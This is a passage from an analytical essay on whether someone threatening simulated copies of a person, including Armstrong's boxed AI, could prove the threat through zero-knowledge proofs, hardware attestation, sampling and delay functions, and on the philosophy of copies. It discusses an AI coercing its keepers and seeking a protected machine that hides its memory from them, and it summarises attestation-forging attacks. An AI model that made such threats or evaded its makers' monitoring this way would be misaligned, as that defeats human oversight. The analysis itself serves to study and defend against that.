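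By default, Song's verifier accepts a response even if just under half of the computation, or just under half of the tokens, breaks the rules. This is reasonable against a company that swaps in a smaller model to save money, because the swap falsifies nearly every step. But a threatener has other motives, and could run the whole computation and then replace just under half of the copy's words. Song's stricter setting of 10% needs 2,073 samples instead of 315, and still lets a threatener change almost one word in ten.

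### Who vouches for the weights

Even a flawless Sable proof shows the target only that weights with a certain hash produced certain text. It does not show whether those weights describe anyone's mind or, if they do, whose.

Sable relies on a public registry for this. When a model comes out, the registry publishes a hash of its weights and a second hash of all the other constants, including the lookup tables. For Qwen2.5-32B, people don't need to trust the registry, because they can download the weights, run the published conversion program and compute both hashes themselves. Solberg insists that the server "must never be the source of either" hash.

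One reason is that a server that supplies the second hash can choose the tables. The exponential table determines how much attention each token gives to each earlier one. A server could fill that table with zeros except for the best match, so that each token attended only to that match. The proof would still verify, since every step would follow the table. The model's weights raise a similar problem, because Sable's security theorem assumes that they all lie between −127 and 127. Recomputing the hash confirms this if the weights are public, but if they are secret, the threatener would have to provide an additional proof.

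In a threat against simulated copies, the threatener is the only source of both hashes, because nobody has published Dave's weights. If the same hashes appear in every proof, Dave knows that the same program wrote all the replies. But he can't tell from the hashes whether that program is a simulation of him, because he has no independent record to compare them with.

A registry for a person is conceivable, though no clinic could create one today. Suppose a clinic scanned Dave's brain, converted the scan into weights in front of witnesses, and published the hash of the weights. If the threatener then stole the weights and proved a run against that hash, Dave would know that the proof was about the clinic's model of him. He would still have to trust that the clinic had scanned his brain and converted the scan accurately.

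### A hidden program or a revealed one

Without a registry, the target would have to examine the program to find out what it is, and the threatener would have to decide whether to let her.

With a system like FlashProve, the threatener can refuse to reveal the weights and still give her a valid proof. FlashProve doesn't hide the architecture, so she would learn an upper limit on the program's size. But a model with 400 billion parameters could have weights that are mostly zeros, or it could be an ordinary chatbot trained on her emails. The threatener could prove further facts about the hidden weights, but only facts that someone can write down as a computation, and nobody knows how to write down "this is Dave" that way.

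Some systems can also hide part of the prompt. Sable's verifier must see the full text, including any instructions the server adds before the client's message, but Song's system lets the provider keep those instructions and the model's private reasoning secret. The threatener could then secretly instruct an ordinary chatbot to play Dave, frightened and trapped in a computer, and get a valid proof for every reply.

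Keeping the weights secret also makes refusals harder to interpret. Sable's integer model is undefined for inputs that push an intermediate value out of its range, and an honest prover then has to give up. Solberg found no such input in 3.45 million tokens of real text or in 160 sequences designed to cause trouble. If a prover claims this has happened, the client can check by running the model when the weights are public, but a target without access to the weights has to trust the threatener.

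She could ask the threatener to show the program to an inspector she trusts, who would serve as a registry by publishing its hash. Anthropic proposes a similar use for FlashProve, in which outside evaluators confirm that the model they tested is the one the public gets. The inspector would need some way to tell whether the program was Dave, though, and he might leave with a copy of it.

The threatener could instead hand over the weights. The target wouldn't learn much by looking at them, since they are billions of small integers, but she could run the program and ask it about things she has never told anyone. If it turned out to be a chatbot doing an impression of her, she could stop worrying about that program. A threatener who used Sable would eventually give the weights away anyway, because each proof reveals a random sample of an encoded version of them, and half of the encoding is enough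 to reconstruct the rest. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal that much, so a threatener who proved a million copies one by one would have given away the weights before finishing 2% of the proofs.

If the program is her, publishing it is itself harmful, because anyone with the file can question it about her life. But it would also let her friends run copies that read the same threat and come to no harm. If the threatener runs N copies and her friends run M, then under Elga's INDIFFERENCE principle her credence that she is one of the threatener's copies is N/(N + M + 1). With a million of each, that is about one half, compared with nearly one if her friends ran none. Her friends would have to frighten a million copies of her to achieve this, and the threatener could respond by running more.

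A target who has the program hardly needs the proof. The integer version always gives the same result for the same prompt, policy and nonce, so she can rerun it and compare. Neither the rerun nor a proof can show whether the threatener ran it too, or on what machine. Song writes that the statement in *FlashProve-Next* is about possession of a valid trace, "not about which GPU executed what".

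## Attested hardware when the threatener owns the machine

Many server processors can sign a statement that identifies the code loaded on them, a feature called remote attestation. An attestation ties a program to a particular physical chip, whereas a proof shows only that somebody has a valid trace. Cloud customers use attestation to check that a provider is running their software unaltered. The target of a threat would have to rely on a chip that the threatener owns, which is a much harder case.

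### From launch to signature

*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes the design in AMD's server chips. A cloud customer's software runs in a virtual machine, one of several simulated computers that share a real one. Normally the provider's control program, the hypervisor, can read and change everything inside. SEV-SNP encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never gets, and it lets the customer check remotely, in five steps, what the server loaded.

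1. *The chip measures the code.* While the server loads the virtual machine, a small security processor on the AMD chip hashes its memory page by page. Each hash covers the previous hash as well as the new page's contents and address. The last one, the *launch measurement*, would therefore be different if anyone had altered a single byte or loaded the pages in another order.
2. *The verifier sends a nonce.* The software inside the virtual machine passes it to the security processor, in a field that holds 64 bytes of the software's choosing.
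3. *The chip signs a report.* The report is about a kilobyte long and contains the launch measurement, the 64 bytes, the chip's identifier and its firmware versions. The chip derives the signing key from secrets that the manufacturer fused into the silicon.
4. *The verifier follows the certificates.* AMD publishes a certificate for the chip's key, signed with a key for that family of processors. AMD's root key signs the family key in turn. The verifier should keep her own copy of the root key, because someone who controls her network connection could send her a fake one.
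5. *She compares the report with what she expected.* The measurement must match the program, the nonce must be hers, and the firmware must be recent enough to have no known holes.

Simulating a mind would probably require GPUs too. NVIDIA's GPUs have their own attestation, so the target would need to check two reports and know that both came from the same computer. Newer AMD systems can bring an attested device inside the virtual machine's protection if the processor, the device and the virtual machine all support it.

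All this takes little time compared with a proof, which in Sable's case takes more than 40 times as long as the computation. According to Asad and colleagues, a virtual machine runs at near-native speed except when it needs something from the hypervisor, and dedicated circuits do the encryption. Checking a report is also quick. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) measured an extra check that took 5.2 milliseconds and added 36% to the time for verifying an Intel report, so ordinary verification took about 14 milliseconds, compared with many seconds for a Sable proof. A threatener who wanted to cover hours of a simulated life, rather than a few thousand words, would have a strong reason to use attestation.

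### What a valid report leaves open

A valid report shows that a genuine AMD chip loaded certain bytes into a protected virtual machine, and that the software there passed on the verifier's nonce. It does not prove the first claim, because the server's owner can pause or stop the virtual machine a second later, and SEV-SNP does not prevent this.

The target gets evidence of a run only if the software records the run in the report. The software could simulate the copy for an hour, hash everything the copy said together with the target's nonce, and put the hash in the report's 64-byte field. If she has read the software and knows that it fills in the field only after finishing the hour, the report is evidence that the hour of simulation took place on that chip, which no proof from the previous section could show her.

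She would also have to ask about the weights. In a typical setup, the launch measurement covers the firmware, the core of the operating system and some startup files, but nothing the machine later reads from a disk, which is almost certainly where the data for a mind would be. The threatener could therefore launch a harmless program and then feed it any weights. The software can prevent this by hashing the weights before using them and including the hash in the attestation, but the target still has no published hash of Dave's weights to compare it with.

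Like the hash in a proof, the launch measurement identifies a program but doesn't show that it is trustworthy. Asad and colleagues point out that a program with a backdoor also gets a valid report. To know which measurement to expect, the verifier has to build the program from its source and get the same bytes, and even a timestamp left in a file can prevent a match. Even if the threatener publishes the source, the target should check it for security holes, which the threatener may have left on purpose. Someone can take over a flawed program after launch, and its later reports will still carry the original measurement.

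Even if the target has read the program, she must trust that AMD hasn't built a backdoor into the chip or lost its root keys, that the security processor's firmware has no exploitable flaws, and that whoever holds the machine doesn't tamper with the hardware. Asad and colleagues note that a cloud company's customers usually don't trust the software it runs on its servers, but do trust it not to open the case and attach probes to the board.

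### The attacks of 2025 and 2026

Between September 2025 and May 2026, researchers published four attacks that undermine this trust. Three need physical access to the server: Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, and WireTap and TEE.fail, both from Georgia Tech and Purdue University. WireTap works on servers with an older type of memory (The Hacker News, 2025), and *TEE.fail* works on servers with the current type (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026). The fourth attack needs only control of the server's software and firmware. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) demonstrates it on Milan, the first generation of AMD chips with SEV-SNP.

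The table's WireTap figures come from SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* and SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*. The other figures come from the researchers or their universities.

| Attack | Access needed | Equipment | What the researchers got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Limited physical access to the motherboard | Under €50 | Protected data from Intel and AMD servers |
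| WireTap | Physical access | Under $1,000 | An Intel attestation key, within 45 minutes |
| TEE.fail | Physical access | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys from fully updated machines; on AMD, signing keys from inside a virtual machine |
| Milan root seed | Control of the server's software and firmware | No special hardware | The secret from which the chip derives its attestation keys |

Earlier work had estimated that the equipment for such physical attacks cost around $170,000. Chuang and colleagues bought theirs second-hand and say that hobbyists could do the same. With an Intel key from a machine that passed every check, they could sign reports about programs running without protection. They also passed NVIDIA's check with an attestation from a different computer. Valid reports for a processor and a GPU therefore don't show that both chips are in the same machine.

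On AMD's chips, TEE.fail extracted signing keys used by software inside a protected virtual machine, but not the attestation key. For a threatener, the signing keys might be enough. Suppose the software that runs the copy creates its own signing key, includes the hash of the matching public key in its attestation report, and signs everything the copy says. A threatener who extracted the signing key could sign any words they liked, and the target would trace the signature back to a genuine report.

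The Milan attack did extract the root seed from which AMD's attestation keys are derived. AMD had planned for someone breaking into old firmware. The chip hashes the seed repeatedly, and newer firmware gets a value from earlier in the chain. Roughly speaking, firmware version 4 gets the seed after 251 hashes, and version 3 gets it after 252. Someone who breaks into version 3 can't undo a hash to get version 4's value, so a verifier who insists on version 4 is safe. But an attacker with the root seed can compute the values for every version, including ones AMD hasn't released, so insisting on recent firmware no longer helps the verifier.

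### How Intel and AMD replied

Both companies consider physical attacks out of scope. In its reply to WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel pointed to a 2021 publication on the limits of its memory encryption and said it didn't plan to register the attacks as a vulnerability. It added that people who rely on a machine "should understand the physical protection properties of the platforms they are trusting." *TEE.fail* (2025) didn't change Intel's position.

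In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD said it planned no mitigations for TEE.fail. It also planned none in response to a report from members of the Battering RAM team, according to its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*. In December 2025, however, AMD released updates against another physical attack, although its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* places that attack outside the threat model too. Chuang and colleagues still expect attacks like theirs to work for the foreseeable future, because Intel has indicated that it can't change the encryption in existing chips with an update.

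These replies are reasonable for cloud customers, whose provider physically secures the machines. AMD's answer to the Milan attack is less convincing. An AMD expert saw no need for action because the attack begins with an older flaw that the company had already disclosed. Shen and Qin explain that this flaw is in code that nobody can change after manufacture, and that AMD's 2021 fix limited an attacker to the keys of outdated firmware. Their attack gets past that limit, so the fix doesn't stop it. Shen and Qin also found that later AMD generations don't have the older flaw. A cautious target can refuse every report from a Milan chip, since AMD's certificates identify the processor family.

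### A threatener with the server at home

Attestation is weakest against a threatener who owns the server, because everyone who relies on it assumes that the person holding the machine won't attack it. KU Leuven's researchers worry about maintenance staff and government agencies, who would have to get into somebody else's data center. The threatener already has the server and can spend a month working on it with the case open. It doesn't need to steal data, since the program in the virtual machine is its own. It only needs to produce a false report that passes the target's checks.

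Some cryptocurrency networks have the same problem because they let strangers join with their own machines, in any location, if the machines present a valid attestation. Chuang and colleagues showed that a dishonest operator in BuilderNet, which helps to assemble Ethereum blocks, could extract the network's secrets and profit by trading ahead of users without anyone noticing.

The reliability of a cryptographic proof doesn't depend on who owns the computer, so Sable's error bound is the same whether the prover runs on a bank's machine or the threatener's. If the target gets both a proof and an attestation for the same run and the attestation is forged, she still has the proof, but she loses the evidence about which machine did the work and when.

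A valid report from the threatener's own machine is still some evidence, because not every bluffer could forge one. Take the illustrative one in ten chance that the program ran. If it did, assume that the threatener can certainly show a valid report. If it didn't, let q be the chance that the threatener shows a forged one. After seeing a report that passes, the target should think that the program ran with probability

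0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9q).

This comes to about 92% if q is 1%, and 18% if q is one half. A low q might be reasonable for a lone blackmailer with no technical skill, but it is hard to defend for anyone who could plausibly simulate a human mind, because university researchers have managed the forgery for less than $1,000.

### Borrowing a data center's reputation

Intel and AMD leave physical security to whoever runs the building, so the obvious fix is to show the verifier which building the machine is in. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) points out that attestation certifies what code is running but gives no evidence of where it is running. The paper adds a second signer, the company that runs the data center.

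One method uses a TPM, a security module that records the software a computer started with. The cloud company certifies the TPMs in its own machines. The verifier gets one report from the processor and another from the TPM, and checks that their startup measurements match. Without that comparison, a cheat could combine a processor report from a machine at home with a TPM report from a real data center. The implementation is for Intel chips on Google Cloud. AMD's chips can't support the method yet because their attestation doesn't cover software loaded after launch. If someone breaks the link between the two reports, the verifier has only ordinary attestation to rely on.

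Rezabek and colleagues justify trusting the cloud provider by assuming that it would lose far more business if caught attacking its own servers than it could gain from the attack. This assumption seems even safer when the customer is making a threat, because the provider gains nothing if the target gives in.

Sakurai's TEE Anchor gets a similar result without a TPM. An organization reads the unique identifier of each of its chips and signs a certificate for it. The verifier checks the attestation as usual, then checks that the organization has certified a chip with the same identifier. Someone who forges reports with a key from his own chip fails this second check, because the manufacturer's certificate ties the key to that chip's identifier, and no reputable organization has certified that chip. The extra check adds about 5 milliseconds, whereas a TPM report takes 300 to 550 milliseconds,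 according to figures Sakurai cites from Rezabek and colleagues.

Any organization can use TEE Anchor, which works with chips from several makers. AMD and Intel have comparable schemes, but each covers only its maker's chips, and AMD's is meant for cloud companies. A separate group, the Proof of Cloud Alliance, keeps a shared register of chips and their locations. Its members add machines by majority vote, after steps such as visiting the machine.

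The reliability of this kind of certificate depends on how well the organization physically secures its machines and keeps its records. Sakurai does not cover attackers who can reach the organization's machines, or chips that someone tampered with before the organization bought them. A stolen Milan root seed could be a problem of the second kind, since the seed stays in the chip when the server changes owners. The organization also has to revoke a server's certificate when it sells the server. Otherwise, a threatener could buy the server second-hand and run it at home with a certificate that is still valid.

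A threatener could use these schemes if it rented its machines from an organization that the target trusts and that has no part in the threat. The target would then find the attestation report much harder to dismiss, but could also ask the provider for help. The provider can't read the encrypted memory, but it can find the machine from the chip's identifier and switch it off. It probably also knows who is paying for the machine. A threatener whose only leverage is the copies would therefore be relying on a provider that could stop them from running.

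The threatener might try to hide which building that is. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (Rezabek, Passerat-Palmbach et al., 2025) suggests that a customer who wants privacy could give a zero-knowledge proof that a machine is in a recognized cloud without disclosing which one. A threatener could do the same. The target would then have to trust every recognized provider, but she could also ask each one to search for a virtual machine with the launch measurement she had received. A provider could probably do this, because its own software loads the virtual machines.

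Hardware attestation doesn't work if the threatener runs the data center. An AI company or a government that simulated people on its own servers could certify the chips itself, and the certificate would show only that the threatener controlled the machine.

### When the keeper owns the chip

Armstrong's boxed AI is in the opposite position, because its makers own the computer it runs on and it cannot physically tamper with the hardware. At worst it might take over the computer's software, and AMD designed SEV-SNP to withstand an attacker who controls the hypervisor. The makers also know who has had access to the hardware. If the AI showed them an attestation report about a program it had loaded, they could trust the report about as much as they trust AMD, unless the chip was a Milan, on which an attacker who controls the software and firmware can forge a report.

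The AI's makers can also read the machine's memory, compare its power use with what several million simulated people would need, or turn it off. Attestation would make reading the memory harder, since a protected virtual machine hides its memory even from the server's owner. An AI that asked for such a machine to prove its threat would be asking its makers to stop watching part of what it does. They would do better to refuse and search for the copies on their own. Dave has only the text terminal, so he would have to ask them to look.

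## How many copies, and are they running now?

A threatener could prove one run, send the same file a million times, and claim that each file proves a separate copy. With Sable, the target often couldn't distinguish these files from proofs of a million separate runs. If the decoding policy always takes the model's highest-ranked token, there are no random choices for the nonce to fix, and running the same prompt again produces nothing new. Solberg notes that a server can then store the proof and resend it whenever someone repeats the prompt, "which is harmless." It is harmless to a customer, who should get the same answer to the same question and doesn't care whether the server did the work twice.

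The threat's second claim is that a certain number of copies are running now, so the target needs evidence of how many runs there are and when they take place. One run and a million identical runs yield the same proof, so receiving that proof many times is still evidence of only one run.

### Giving each copy its own seed

The obvious remedy is to make the runs differ, as Sable already does when it proves several texts in one batch. It derives a single seed from the client's nonce, the weight commitment, the prompts and the decoding policy, then uses the seed to generate a list of random numbers. If each reply is 100 tokens long, the first text uses the first 100 numbers to pick its tokens, the second uses the next 100, and so on. In a threat, the target would supply the nonce, and copy number 417,203 would have to use the numbers for its position, so the threatener couldn't pass off one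 copy's proof as another's.

Different seeds don't guarantee different runs, though. In Sable, the random numbers affect only which token the model picks, so if two copies say the same sentence, the rest of the computation is the same for both. Suppose the most likely refusal is 20 tokens long, and each token has a 90% chance of being picked. About 12% of the copies will then give exactly that refusal, which is roughly 120,000 out of a million. The threatener could run the model on that sentence once and reuse the result in 120,000 proofs. The target should count different traces instead of different seeds.

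For the traces to differ throughout, the seed would have to affect every part of the computation, perhaps by adding a little noise to each simulated neuron at each step. But Armstrong's copies frighten Dave because they have the same five minutes of experience as he does. If the noise gives a copy different thoughts, Dave can tell that he isn't that copy. The noise would have to change the arithmetic everywhere without changing anything the copy notices, and nobody knows whether that is possible in a simulated brain.

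The threatener could also use less computation by simulating the five minutes once, saving the result, and starting a million copies from there. Each copy would remember reading the threat, but only one run would have read it. While Dave is reading, a plain count would give two readers, himself and one copy, so under INDIFFERENCE, his credence in being the copy would be 1/2 instead of nearly 1. Proofs about the full traces wouldn't reveal this, because the threatener could put the same five minutes at the start of every trace. To rule it out, the target has to insist that the noise begin when the simulation does.

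### Proving a million runs from a sample of 100

If each copy's run were the size of Sable's 4,096-token test, a million proofs would cost about $64,000 at Solberg's price of 6.4 cents each, and a thousand GPUs could produce them in 26 hours. But the target would have to check about 141 terabytes of proofs, which would take one processor core 220 days. Proving runs in batches would save the threatener time, since Sable proved four texts of that length together in 253 seconds, compared with 370 seconds for four separate proofs.

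Neither party needs a million proofs if the target checks a random sample.

1. The threatener runs all the copies and hashes each one's full trace.
2. It hashes the million hashes in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues for 20 rounds until it has a single hash, which it sends to the target. This structure is called a Merkle tree.
3. The target picks 100 random numbers between one and a million.
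4. For each number, the threatener proves that run and supplies the 20 or so other hashes that show its place in the tree.

The threatener has to commit to its runs before it learns which ones the target will pick, so it can't run only those. If 5% of the runs are missing and the target picks 100 at random, the chance that all 100 are real is 0.95^100, or 0.6%, so she catches the threatener 99.4% of the time. The 100 proofs cost $6.40 and take her about half an hour to check.

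Sampling is a good way to count runs, because one missing run barely changes the total, though it can easily miss a false step within a run. If 1,000 of a million claimed copies were missing, a hundred samples would probably not reveal it, but the remaining 999,000 would be no less of a threat than the full million.

The threatener must commit to the traces, not just the replies, because replies may be easy to guess. If nearly every copy says "No," the threatener could commit to a million "No"s and then run only the copies the target picks. The target must also choose the sample herself. If a hash of the commitment chose it, a threatener with 5% of the runs missing could keep altering the commitment until the sample included none of them, which would take about 170 attempts. Reducing the chance of success per attempt to Sable's error rate would require sampling about 1,400 runs.

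A threatener that has run many copies of someone can prove it without much trouble. The proof would show that the runs took place, but the copies could all have stopped by the time it arrives.

### Why separate files don't show separate runs

Filecoin, a network that pays its members in cryptocurrency to store other people's files, has a similar counting problem. A customer might pay for ten copies of a file in case some disks fail. A dishonest provider could keep one copy and use it to answer every check on the other nine.

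Filecoin's *proofs of replication* prevent this by making every copy different on disk. The provider "seals" each copy by encoding it with data that includes the provider's identity and the copy's number. Two sealed copies of the same file look unrelated, so having one doesn't help the provider prove that it has the other. Sealing is deliberately slow. It takes hours for a standard 32-gibibyte unit because it relies on a long chain of hashes that the provider can't simply divide among many processors. Every day, the provider has half an hour to prove that it holds pieces of its sealed data that the network selects at random. A provider that had kept only the original file would not have time to seal it again.

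A threatener could seal a million copies of a mind's program and pass all these checks for years without running any of them. For a program the size of Sable's main test model, the copies would take up about 32 petabytes, so the target would at least learn that the threatener had a lot of storage.

A threatener could also run a million copies from one stored program, just as the four texts in one of Solberg's batches all come from a single committed set of weights. A count of stored programs would then be far lower than the number of running copies.

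### What a proof can show about time

A nonce (a random number from the target) sets the earliest possible time for a run, and the threatener's commitment sets the latest. If the target sends a nonce at noon that affects the whole trace, and the commitment reaches her at one o'clock, the run happened between noon and one. She still doesn't know whether the million runs were in progress throughout that hour or whether a fast computer did them one after another in the last few minutes.

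A *verifiable delay function*, which Dan Boneh, Joseph Bonneau, Benedikt Bünz and Ben Fisch defined in 2018, can set a minimum time for a computation. It requires a fixed number of steps that must be done in order, so more processors don't help much, but its result is quick to check. One example repeatedly squares a number modulo the product of two primes. Starting from 2 modulo 77, the results are 4, 16, 25, 9 and 4. With a large enough modulus, there is no known way to get the trillionth result much faster than by doing a trillion squarings, unless you know the two primes.

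Anyone who knows the primes can take a shortcut. Since 77 is 7 × 11, powers of 2 modulo 77 repeat every 30 steps. Squaring 2 five times gives 2^32, which therefore equals 2^2, or 4, modulo 77. The target could use this shortcut to check the answer if she chose the primes and kept them secret. If the threatener chose them, it could fake an hour of squaring in an instant.

An hour of squaring doesn't show that anyone spent the hour simulating a mind. To connect the two, the threatener would have to alternate between them. After each stretch of simulation, it would hash the copy's state, square the hash repeatedly for a minute, and use the result as the source of noise for the next stretch. No copy could get through 60 stretches in much less than an hour, so a million copies that all did so between noon and one would have been in progress at the same time. The computer could still have switched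 among them and worked on only one at any instant.

The target would also have to guess how fast the threatener's hardware can square numbers. If she is online, she can instead send a new nonce every minute and require a commitment before she sends the next one. Her own clock then times the run, so she doesn't need the delay function.

For a longer run, the threatener could use *incrementally verifiable computation*, which Paul Valiant introduced in 2008. It applies the recursion described earlier while the program runs, so that each new proof shows that the previous one passed verification. The proof stays about the same size however long the run gets, and the threatener can send an up-to-date one at any point.

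Sable can't do this yet, but Solberg has built part of what it would need. Checking a 4,096-token proof takes 4.2 million hash operations, and the main part of proving each operation takes 2.8 microseconds. That part would therefore take about 12 seconds, compared with 92.5 seconds for the original proof. The 12 seconds doesn't include the rest of the recursive proof.

Even a recent proof covers only steps that the computer has already taken. The threatener can send the proof and stop the program a second later. If the target asks for another proof after a minute and gets one, she learns that the run lasted until then, but not whether it will continue. If she gets no answer, she can't conclude that the run has stopped, since the threatener may have chosen not to reply. A program that has run for a month will probably run for another minute, but that is a guess about the machine and its owner,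 and cryptography can't prove it.

How much it matters whether the copies are running now depends on the target's concern. If she wants to protect them, she needs to know whether any are still running. If she is afraid that she is a copy herself, a run that ended last week could matter just as much. Elga's centered worlds specify a time as well as a person, so she might be a copy that had her present experiences last week.

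### Whether identical copies have separate experiences

The target may accept that a million identical copies are running and still doubt that they have a million separate experiences. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) argues that two brains in exactly the same conscious state have two experiences, a view he calls Duplication. He calls the alternative, that they share one experience, Unification.

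One of his arguments is ethical. If Unification is true, copying a brain in severe pain adds no pain to the world. The universe may also be infinite, in which case every possible human brain state probably exists somewhere, whatever anyone does. Unification would then imply that nobody can cause any pain. Under Unification, your brain might also start producing experience at 10:32 tonight, when it enters a state no other brain is ever in, and stop at 10:34.

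Bostrom also argues that Unification would make it hard to learn from observation. Suppose the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang is 2.7 kelvin. In an infinite universe, a small fraction of observers will get a faulty reading of 3.1 kelvin. Normally you can assume you aren't one of them because they are rare. Under Unification, each possible experience exists only once, however many brains have it, so experiences of the wrong reading are as common as experiences of the right one.

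The only explicit opinion Bostrom found in the literature was against Duplication. Zuboff (1990) imagined two brains on an operating table, both receiving the same stimulation. On Bostrom's account, someone exchanges small pieces of the two brains until all of their matter has changed places. Zuboff argues that you never move during this process but end up on the other side of the table, so you must have been on both sides all along. Bostrom answers that there are two streams of experience throughout, and that it makes no difference to Duplication whether the brains changed places or only exchanged their matter.

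His arguments show how odd Unification would be but don't show that it is false, and some people don't share his intuitions. In *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, Wei Dai imagines that humanity lives in 100 identical simulations whose owner is running out of money. The owner can keep one simulation for certain, or accept a 1% chance of keeping all 100 and a 99% chance of losing them all. The expected number of surviving simulations is one either way, but Wei Dai prefers the certain option and concludes that additional identical copies add little value. In the comments, one reader rejects Bostrom's view of torture and regards two synchronized copies as "one individual in two places."

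Wei Dai's preference is compatible with Duplication, because someone could believe in 100 separate streams of experience and still care most that one of them continues. *Replication Ethics* (2017) separates these two ideas. Repeated simulations of a person might be distinct lives and still add no value for her, or they might be a single life, which would make sense if consciousness depends only on how information is processed, not where or how often. Wei Dai's case is also about preserving lives worth living, and someone who sees little point in a hundredth happy copy might still object to torturing a hundredth victim.

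If Duplication is right, something must make two runs count as two. Bostrom imagines a computer made of copper wires that is running a conscious program. Someone splits every wire lengthwise with a thin sheet of insulation and does the same to every other part, until there are two computers carrying the same signals. No current was crossing between the halves, so each carries on as before. But the split changes what would happen if something blocked one half of a wire. Before the split, current could have flowed around the obstacle through the other half. Afterward it can't, so the two computers could start to behave differently. Bostrom thinks this kind of independence separates two minds from one. If the insulation leaks, he argues, the number of minds might not be a whole number.

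A cryptographic proof can't detect such a split, because both halves produce the same trace. If the wires are thick enough, a threatener could double the number of minds by adding insulation, without computing anything new. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) say that two runs of a program produce "twice as much" conscious experience as one, but only if the runs are independent. On that view, the target needs to know how the machine is wired as well as how many runs there were.

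Real computers make the count even harder. Shiller (2025) points out in *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors of a GPU cluster?* that clusters running language models often interweave the computations for many chats. If each chat would be conscious when run alone, the cluster might contain many minds or at most one, and he finds both views coherent. If a threatener ran its copies this way, it could give an exact number of runs, but no one would know how many minds they produced.

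Unification wouldn't help the target much. A million identical tortures would count as one, but that one would still last a thousand years. The threatener could also give the copies different seeds once the torture began, so their experiences would no longer be identical.

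## What a proof is worth to someone who may be a copy

So far, the target has checked every proof on her own computer. But if she is one of the copies, her laptop, the coins she tosses and the friend she phones for a second opinion are all parts of a program on the threatener's machine, and the threatener can decide what she learns from each.

Cryptographers have thought about verifiers in this position since the 1980s, though for reasons unrelated to simulated people. Their definition of zero knowledge depends on what someone with power over the verifier could fake.

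### Fooling a verifier with a time machine

Cryptographers define exactly what it means for a zero-knowledge proof to reveal nothing by using a *simulator*, which here has nothing to do with simulating minds. *Gödel in Cryptography* (Ilango, 2025) describes it as an efficient algorithm that lets the verifier reproduce, on her own, any conversation she could have with the prover. If she could have written the conversation without the prover's secret, she can't have learned the secret from it. *How To Simulate It* (Lindell, 2017) notes that the definition of secure encryption uses the same idea.

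*The most unhelpful possible way to prove something* retells a story about a cave. Two paths, A and B, lead from the entrance to opposite sides of a locked door, and Peggy says she knows the magic word that opens it. She takes one of the paths while Victor looks away. He then calls out A or B, and she has to come back by that path. If she doesn't know the word, she can only return the way she went in, so she has an even chance of passing each round and, as in the cola test, almost no chance of passing 20 in a row.

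Victor can't use a film of the 20 rounds to convince anyone else, because he and Peggy could have agreed on the letters beforehand. He could even do what a simulator does and make the film with someone who doesn't know the word, keeping only the rounds that went right. That would take about 40 attempts, and the result would look just like a film of the real Peggy.

Victor has good reason to be convinced by a real conversation even if a fake one looks the same, because he chose each letter after Peggy had gone in and she couldn't go back and choose again. An April Fools' post, *zero knowledge proofs inherently flawed* (2013), presented the resemblance as a fatal bug. Green explains in *Zero Knowledge Proofs* (2017) that the simulator may do things to the verifier that would never happen in the real world, such as rewinding it. He adds in the first part of that primer, *Zero Knowledge Proofs*,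 that a verifier fooled with such a "time machine" can't tell the difference.

If Victor is a program on the threatener's computer, the threatener can actually rewind him. Peggy can then fool him without knowing the word. She enters by path A and, if Victor calls B, restores him to the state he was in before she entered. He remembers only the rounds in which she came out by the path he called, so after about 40 attempts, instead of about a million, he is sure that she knows the word.

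Sumchecks have the same weakness. In the earlier example, a prover who knew that the first challenge would be 4 could get a false sum accepted by sending the line 77X + 18. If the skeptic is a copy, the threatener can wait until she draws the 4, rewind her, and then send that line. She will draw 4 again if the threatener restores her and her coins to exactly the same state. Bostrom (2025) suggests in *The Simulation Argument FAQ* that simulators could similarly deal with any discrepancy by editing people's brains or rerunning the simulation from a save point.

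A proof that arrives as a single file doesn't solve this. Many such proofs depend on a public string of random-looking data, and whoever generates the string can keep a trapdoor that lets them simulate proofs of false statements. Krenn, Samelin and Slamanig (2025) designed a secure signature scheme around a simulated proof that 1 = 2. Looking up the official string online doesn't help a copy, because the threatener controls what she finds.

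She might instead take her random numbers from a public blockchain, a shared record that many computers keep extending. *Time Traveling Simulators Using Blockchains and Their Applications* (2022) discusses a model in which the simulator has no control over the blockchain, so rewinding the verifier would not rewind the blockchain. But a copy can see the blockchain only through the threatener's machine, which could show her the same entries each time it rewinds her.

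### Protocols that survive rewinding

A copy acts as the verifier, and the threatener, who acts as the prover, can reset it. Ran Canetti, Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali studied the reverse case in 2000. In their model the verifier resets the prover and makes it reuse its random numbers, which can happen to a smart card that doesn't reliably keep its state. A protocol has *resettable zero knowledge* if it gives away no secrets even then. They showed, under standard assumptions, that such protocols exist for every statement in NP, the class of statements with a solution that is quick to check, such as "this sudoku has a solution". This result would protect a threatener's secrets from a target who could reset the threatener's prover.

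*Resettably-Sound Zero-Knowledge and its Applications* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2001) considers a verifier that the prover can reset. The verifier draws its random numbers once, and a cheating prover can run many sessions against those same numbers, going back to any earlier point and continuing differently. The protocol has *resettable soundness* if a false statement still has only a negligible chance of passing in any session.

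Most familiar zero-knowledge protocols are not resettably sound. *How to Rewind with Minimal Interaction* describes rewinding as the main way to build simulators. If a protocol's simulator treats the verifier as a black box, only sending it messages and rewinding it, then a prover who can rewind the verifier can run the simulator as an attack. On a true statement, the attack produces a conversation that the verifier accepts. If the protocol were resettably sound, the attack would fail on a false statement, so anyone could tell true statements from false ones by running the simulator against their own verifier. Such a protocol can therefore be resettably sound only for statements that people could quickly check without a prover. For harder statements, a prover who can rewind the verifier can convince it of something false.

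Barak and his coauthors avoided this limit with a different kind of simulator, which reads the verifier's code instead of treating it as a black box. They proved that if collision-free hash functions exist, every statement in NP has a resettably sound zero-knowledge argument. The verifier can compute each challenge from a secret key and all the messages so far. A prover who rewinds the verifier and changes a message then faces a new, unpredictable challenge, so each rewind gives the prover only one more guess.

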